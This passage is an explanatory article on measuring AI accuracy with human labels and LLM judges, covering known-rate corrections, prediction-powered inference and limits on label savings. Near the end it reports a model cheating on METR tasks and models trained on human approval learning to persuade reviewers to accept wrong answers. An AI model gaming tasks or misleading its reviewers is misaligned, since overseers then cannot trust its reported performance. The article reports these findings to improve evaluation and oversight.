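| 50% | 385 | 1,068 | 9,604 |
| 80% | 246 | 683 | 6,147 |
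| 95% | 73 | 203 | 1,825 |

The required sample size hardly depends on the size of the pool. A small correction lowers it from 683 to 640 for a pool of 10,000 comments, and it stays at 683 for a million.

Moderators should label the sample without seeing the classifier's answers, to avoid automation bias, and the developer should keep the sampled comments out of training. An audit of this size still provides little information about rare errors. If the pool contains 20 polite insults, the sample has about a one-in-four chance of including none.

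### Correcting a judge whose error rates are known

A judge model could grade all 10,000 answers cheaply, but the share it passes is usually not the share that is right. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, illustrate this with a judge that passes 90% of right answers, its hit rate, and 30% of wrong ones, its false-alarm rate. If the classifier's true accuracy is θ, the judge will pass a share of

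0.9 × θ + 0.3 × (1 − θ).

| True accuracy | Share the judge passes |
|---|---|
| 30% | 48% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 75% | 75% |
| 90% | 84% |

The judge overestimates the accuracy of weak classifiers and underestimates that of strong ones. It shrinks every difference in accuracy to 60% of its real size, so an improvement from 50% to 90% looks like one from 60% to 84%.

Solving the equation for θ removes the bias:

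accuracy = (share passed − false-alarm rate)/(hit rate − false-alarm rate).

If the judge passes 80% of the answers, the model's estimated accuracy is (0.8 − 0.3)/(0.9 − 0.3) = 83%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

The denominator, called Youden's J, measures how well the judge separates right answers from wrong ones. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes both kinds equally often. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) notes that the method requires a nonzero J. A small J is also a problem, because small changes in the judge's pass rate then cause large changes in the estimate. For example, if the hit rate is 0.85 and the false-alarm rate is 0.75, the estimate is 80% when the judge passes 83% of the answers and 100% when it passes 85%.

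In practice, moderators have to estimate both rates by labelling some answers that the judge has also graded. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the result. With n answers graded by the judge alone, m₁ right answers and m₀ wrong answers in the labelled set, hit rate q₁, false-alarm rate f and pass rate p, it is

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁]/J².

If the rates in the example were known exactly, the standard error would be 0.7 points. If moderators estimate them from 100 right and 100 wrong answers, it rises to 4.4 points. Measuring accuracy on 200 random answers, without a judge, would give a standard error of 2.6 points.

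Dividing the labels better between right and wrong answers helps a little. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten answers of each kind first, then adding the rest where they reduce uncertainty most. In this example, the best split is about 153 right answers and 47 wrong ones, which still leaves a standard error of 3.9 points. The correction is therefore worthwhile only if the judge is much better than this one or the website can reuse error rates from earlier labels.

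### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, measures the judge's overall bias directly. Suppose the judge passes 85% of 10,000 answers. Moderators label another 200 random answers from the same source, and the judge grades those too. It passes 86% of them, while the moderators pass 78%. The judge's pass rate is therefore 8 points too high, and the corrected estimate is 85% − 8% = 77%.

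Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, give the variance as

(variance of the judge's verdicts)/N + (variance of judge minus human)/n,

where N is the number of answers with only a judge's verdict and n is the number with human labels. The second term depends on how often the judge and the moderators disagree. Suppose the 200 labelled answers divide like this:

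| | Judge passes | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Moderators pass | 150 | 6 |
| Moderators reject | 22 | 22 |

The difference between the two verdicts is 1 on 22 answers, −1 on six and 0 on the rest, so its variance is 28/200 − 0.08² = 0.134. The total variance is 0.1275/10,000 + 0.134/200 = 0.00068, which gives a standard error of 2.6 points. The moderators' 200 labels alone would give 2.9 points, and matching 2.6 without the judge would take about 250 labels.

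With a poor judge, the second term can be so large that the result is worse than ignoring the judge. A later version of the method therefore multiplies the judge's contribution by a number λ:

estimate = share moderators pass + λ × (judge's share on the pool − judge's share on the sample).

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best value here is about 0.65, which gives an estimate of 77.4% and makes the 200 labels as informative as about 285 labels without the judge.

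The method fails if the labelled answers aren't a random sample of the answers being tested. Suppose moderators labelled the output of an older classifier that was right half the time. With a hit rate of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.3, the judge passed 60% of its answers, 10 points too many. The new classifier is right 83% of the time, and the judge passes 80% of its answers. Subtracting the old bias gives 70%, 13 points too low. The correction with known rates gives 83%, as long as the judge's hit and false-alarm rates haven't changed. Lee and colleagues prefer that correction for this reason.

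### When a correction makes a comparison worse

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested whether a judge's error rates stay the same from one model to the next. He compared two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on exam questions with known answers. The table shows Gemma's lead in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge.

| Method | Maths | Biology |
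|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Judge's raw verdicts | −4.6 | −12.7 |
| Known-rates correction, same rates for both models | −8.9 | −33.0 |
| Known-rates correction, separate rates | −3.7 | −0.2 |
| Prediction-powered inference with tuned λ | −0.9 | +14.9 |

In biology, Gemma was the better model, but the correction with shared rates put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points. When both models share the same rates, the false-alarm rate cancels out of the difference, so the correction only divides the raw difference by J, which can enlarge a wrong difference but never reverse its sign.

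The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's biology answers (J = 0.09) than Qwen's (J = 0.38). Self-preference could cause a similar gap if one of the models were also the judge. Using separate rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval then ran from −64 to +53 points. Prediction-powered inference got the direction right, but its interval of 6 to 24 points missed the true value.

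Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two. A large difference is a clear warning against using shared rates, but shared rates can mislead even when the difference is small. In maths, the two values of J were 0.40 and 0.52, a difference that chance could explain, yet correcting with shared rates still gave the wrong model a significant lead. When two models are nearly equal, even a small remaining bias can change which one ranks higher.

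### Why a weaker judge can't save more than half the labels

Dorner and colleagues asked how many human labels any such correction could save. They showed that if the judge agrees with the gold labels on at least half of the answers, but no more often than the model under test is right, no unbiased method can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half, however many verdicts the judge supplies.

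To see where the limit comes from, suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right, and the judge also makes ten mistakes. The judge helps most if it rejects all ten wrong answers and, by mistake, ten right ones. Then every answer it passes is right and half of the 20 it rejects are wrong, so human labels are needed only to find out how many of those 20 are wrong.

Without the judge, the variance of a single right-or-wrong result is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. With the judge, uncertainty remains only in the fifth that the judge rejects, and the variance is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05. The number of labels needed is proportional to the variance, so one label with the judge is worth 0.09/0.05 = 1.8 labels without it.

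In this best arrangement, the factor is twice the model's accuracy, so it approaches 2 only as accuracy approaches 100%. At 80% accuracy, the factor is 1.6, which would reduce the 683 labels to about 427.

The full proof has two steps. Dorner and colleagues first use the Cramér-Rao bound, a general limit on the precision of unbiased estimates, to show that no unbiased method beats prediction-powered inference with the best λ. Its gain is at most

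1/(1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the gold labels. They then search for the error rates that make ρ² as large as possible under their assumption, and find that it can't exceed one half.

The measured savings were smaller. On the MMLU exam questions and on MT-Bench, which compares chatbot answers, the savings factor stayed below two except when leading 2024 models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MMLU, it was often well below two. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts raised the factor, but not above two for the strongest models.

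The limit doesn't apply when judging is easier than answering or the judge is better than the model. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from 2 to 4. A website that uses a small classifier and a much stronger judge could therefore need fewer than half as many human labels. The theorem also assumes random sampling. Labelling each subject separately could in principle save more labels, but when GPT-4 judged stronger models, the factor stayed below two in all 57 MMLU subjects.

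A judge's high agreement with the gold labels is a poor guide to how many human labels it can save. If a classifier is right 95% of the time, a judge that marks every classification correct will agree with the gold labels 95% of the time but provide no information.

A judge's errors can even reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge labels 100 comments, 80 of them correctly, and the website scores two classifiers against those labels. Classifier A is right on the same 80 comments and five more, and classifier B is right on the same 80 and ten more. Because there are only two classes, a classifier agrees with the judge whenever both are wrong. A therefore matches the judge on 95 comments and B on only 90, although B is more accurate. Random errors do much less harm. When Dorner and colleagues simulated a judge that was right only 60% of the time but erred at random, the ranking of models barely changed.

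### Limiting the judge's error rates, and keeping them current

The theorem covers only unbiased methods, so accepting a little bias is another way to save labels. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate the model's accuracy and the judge's error rates together, but allow each error rate to vary only within a range that the human labels support. In the example with 200 labels, the judge passed 22 of the 44 answers that moderators rejected, a false-alarm rate of 50%. Their method would keep the estimate of this rate between about 42% and 58%, even if a value outside that range fit the judge's other verdicts better.

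One of their tests estimated the error rate of a small language model that classified toxic comments, using a larger model as the judge. The method reduced the mean squared error of the estimate, which combines bias and variance, by up to about 9% compared with earlier methods. When the researchers also grouped comments by the judge's confidence and estimated an error rate for each group, the reduction reached about 23%. On a dataset of unsafe chatbot answers, the reduction exceeded 30% when labels were scarce.

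A 30% reduction has the same effect as adding roughly 43% more labels, but a 9% reduction has the same effect as adding only 10% more. If the ranges are wrong, some bias can remain no matter how many answers the judge grades. When errors are rare, the range for how often the judge rejects good answers is the most important to get right, because there are so many good answers it could reject.

Judges also become less accurate as the models they grade improve. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three judge models to pick the correct solution from pairs of solutions to hard maths problems. They trained the judges on solutions from older models that solved 17% to 26% of the problems, then tested them on solutions from newer models that solved 42% to 50%.

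With each of three training methods, every judge did worse on the newer models' solutions, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Retraining on those solutions improved accuracy by 0.3 to 7.6 points. Most judges also did worse, by up to 10.2 points, on problems that hadn't appeared in their training.

These were fairly small judges with special training, so the figures may not apply to a leading general model given only grading instructions. But a judge's error rates can change when the model under test changes. The website should therefore label a new random sample whenever it replaces its classifier, even if the judge stays the same.

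### When one ruling changes the result

Sometimes the choice of what counts as correct affects a result more than the sample size does. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half of the time, which it calls the model's time horizon. It measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would need to do it. In June 2026, METR put the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted attempts in which the model had cheated. METR called none of these figures robust.

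The highest figure is more than 20 times the lowest, although all three are for the same model. METR fits a curve to the model's success rate on tasks of different lengths and finds where the curve crosses 50%. If few tasks are long enough to estimate that part of the curve precisely, a handful of rulings can move the crossing point a long way.

The website faces a milder version of this with comments that divide its moderators. Suppose 41 of the 683 comments in the audit are like the chess comment. The classifier's measured accuracy is 6 percentage points higher if its answers on those 41 all count as right than if they all count as wrong. That gap is twice the margin of error, and a larger sample wouldn't reduce the gap, because the share of disputed comments would stay about the same.

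The operators should therefore write down how they will count disputed comments before they see the classifier's answers. They can also report the result under both the strictest and most lenient ways of counting. If the classifier scores 77% under one and 83% under the other, it meets a 75% requirement either way, but whether it meets an 80% requirement depends on how the disputed comments are counted.

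### When the reviewers are wrong

All of these methods treat the human label as correct. If reviewers make mistakes, the result measures how often they approve of the model's answers rather than how often those answers are correct. This is most dangerous when the model was trained on human approval, because answers that fool reviewers get the same reward as correct ones.

In 2024, Wen and colleagues trained language models on rewards designed to predict human approval, then gave people a few minutes to check each answer. The training made the models better at convincing people but not at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on questions about long passages and 18 points on programming.

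A change of that size can make a model seem more accurate when it isn't. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, and reviewers accept 90% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. They accept 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 70% of its answers overall. If training raises the acceptance rate for wrong answers to 65%, they accept 80% overall, although the model is still right only 60% of the time. Correcting a judge model against these reviewers' labels would reproduce the error. Adding reviewers wouldn't remove it if the same persuasive answer misled most of them.

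Giving reviewers more time, the source material and expert help should reduce such mistakes. Reviewers could also get help from a second model. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to critique computer code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and made fewer false reports.

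In 2025, Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested people who checked facts with an AI assistant. The assistant improved their accuracy, but they relied on it too much when it showed its own verdict, explanation and confidence. When it showed only search results and evidence, they were better at judging when to trust it. The website could likewise show moderators the earlier messages and the relevant line of the policy, without a suggested label.

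When a requirement is exact, a program test or a proof is usually a better reference than a reviewer, because persuasive wording has no effect on it. A test can also run a sorting program on thousands of lists, which no reviewer has time to do. Reviewers should spend their time checking that the test covers the important cases and that the statement being proved matches what the user asked for. They should also read a random sample of the answers that passed, to catch any that don't actually meet the requirement.
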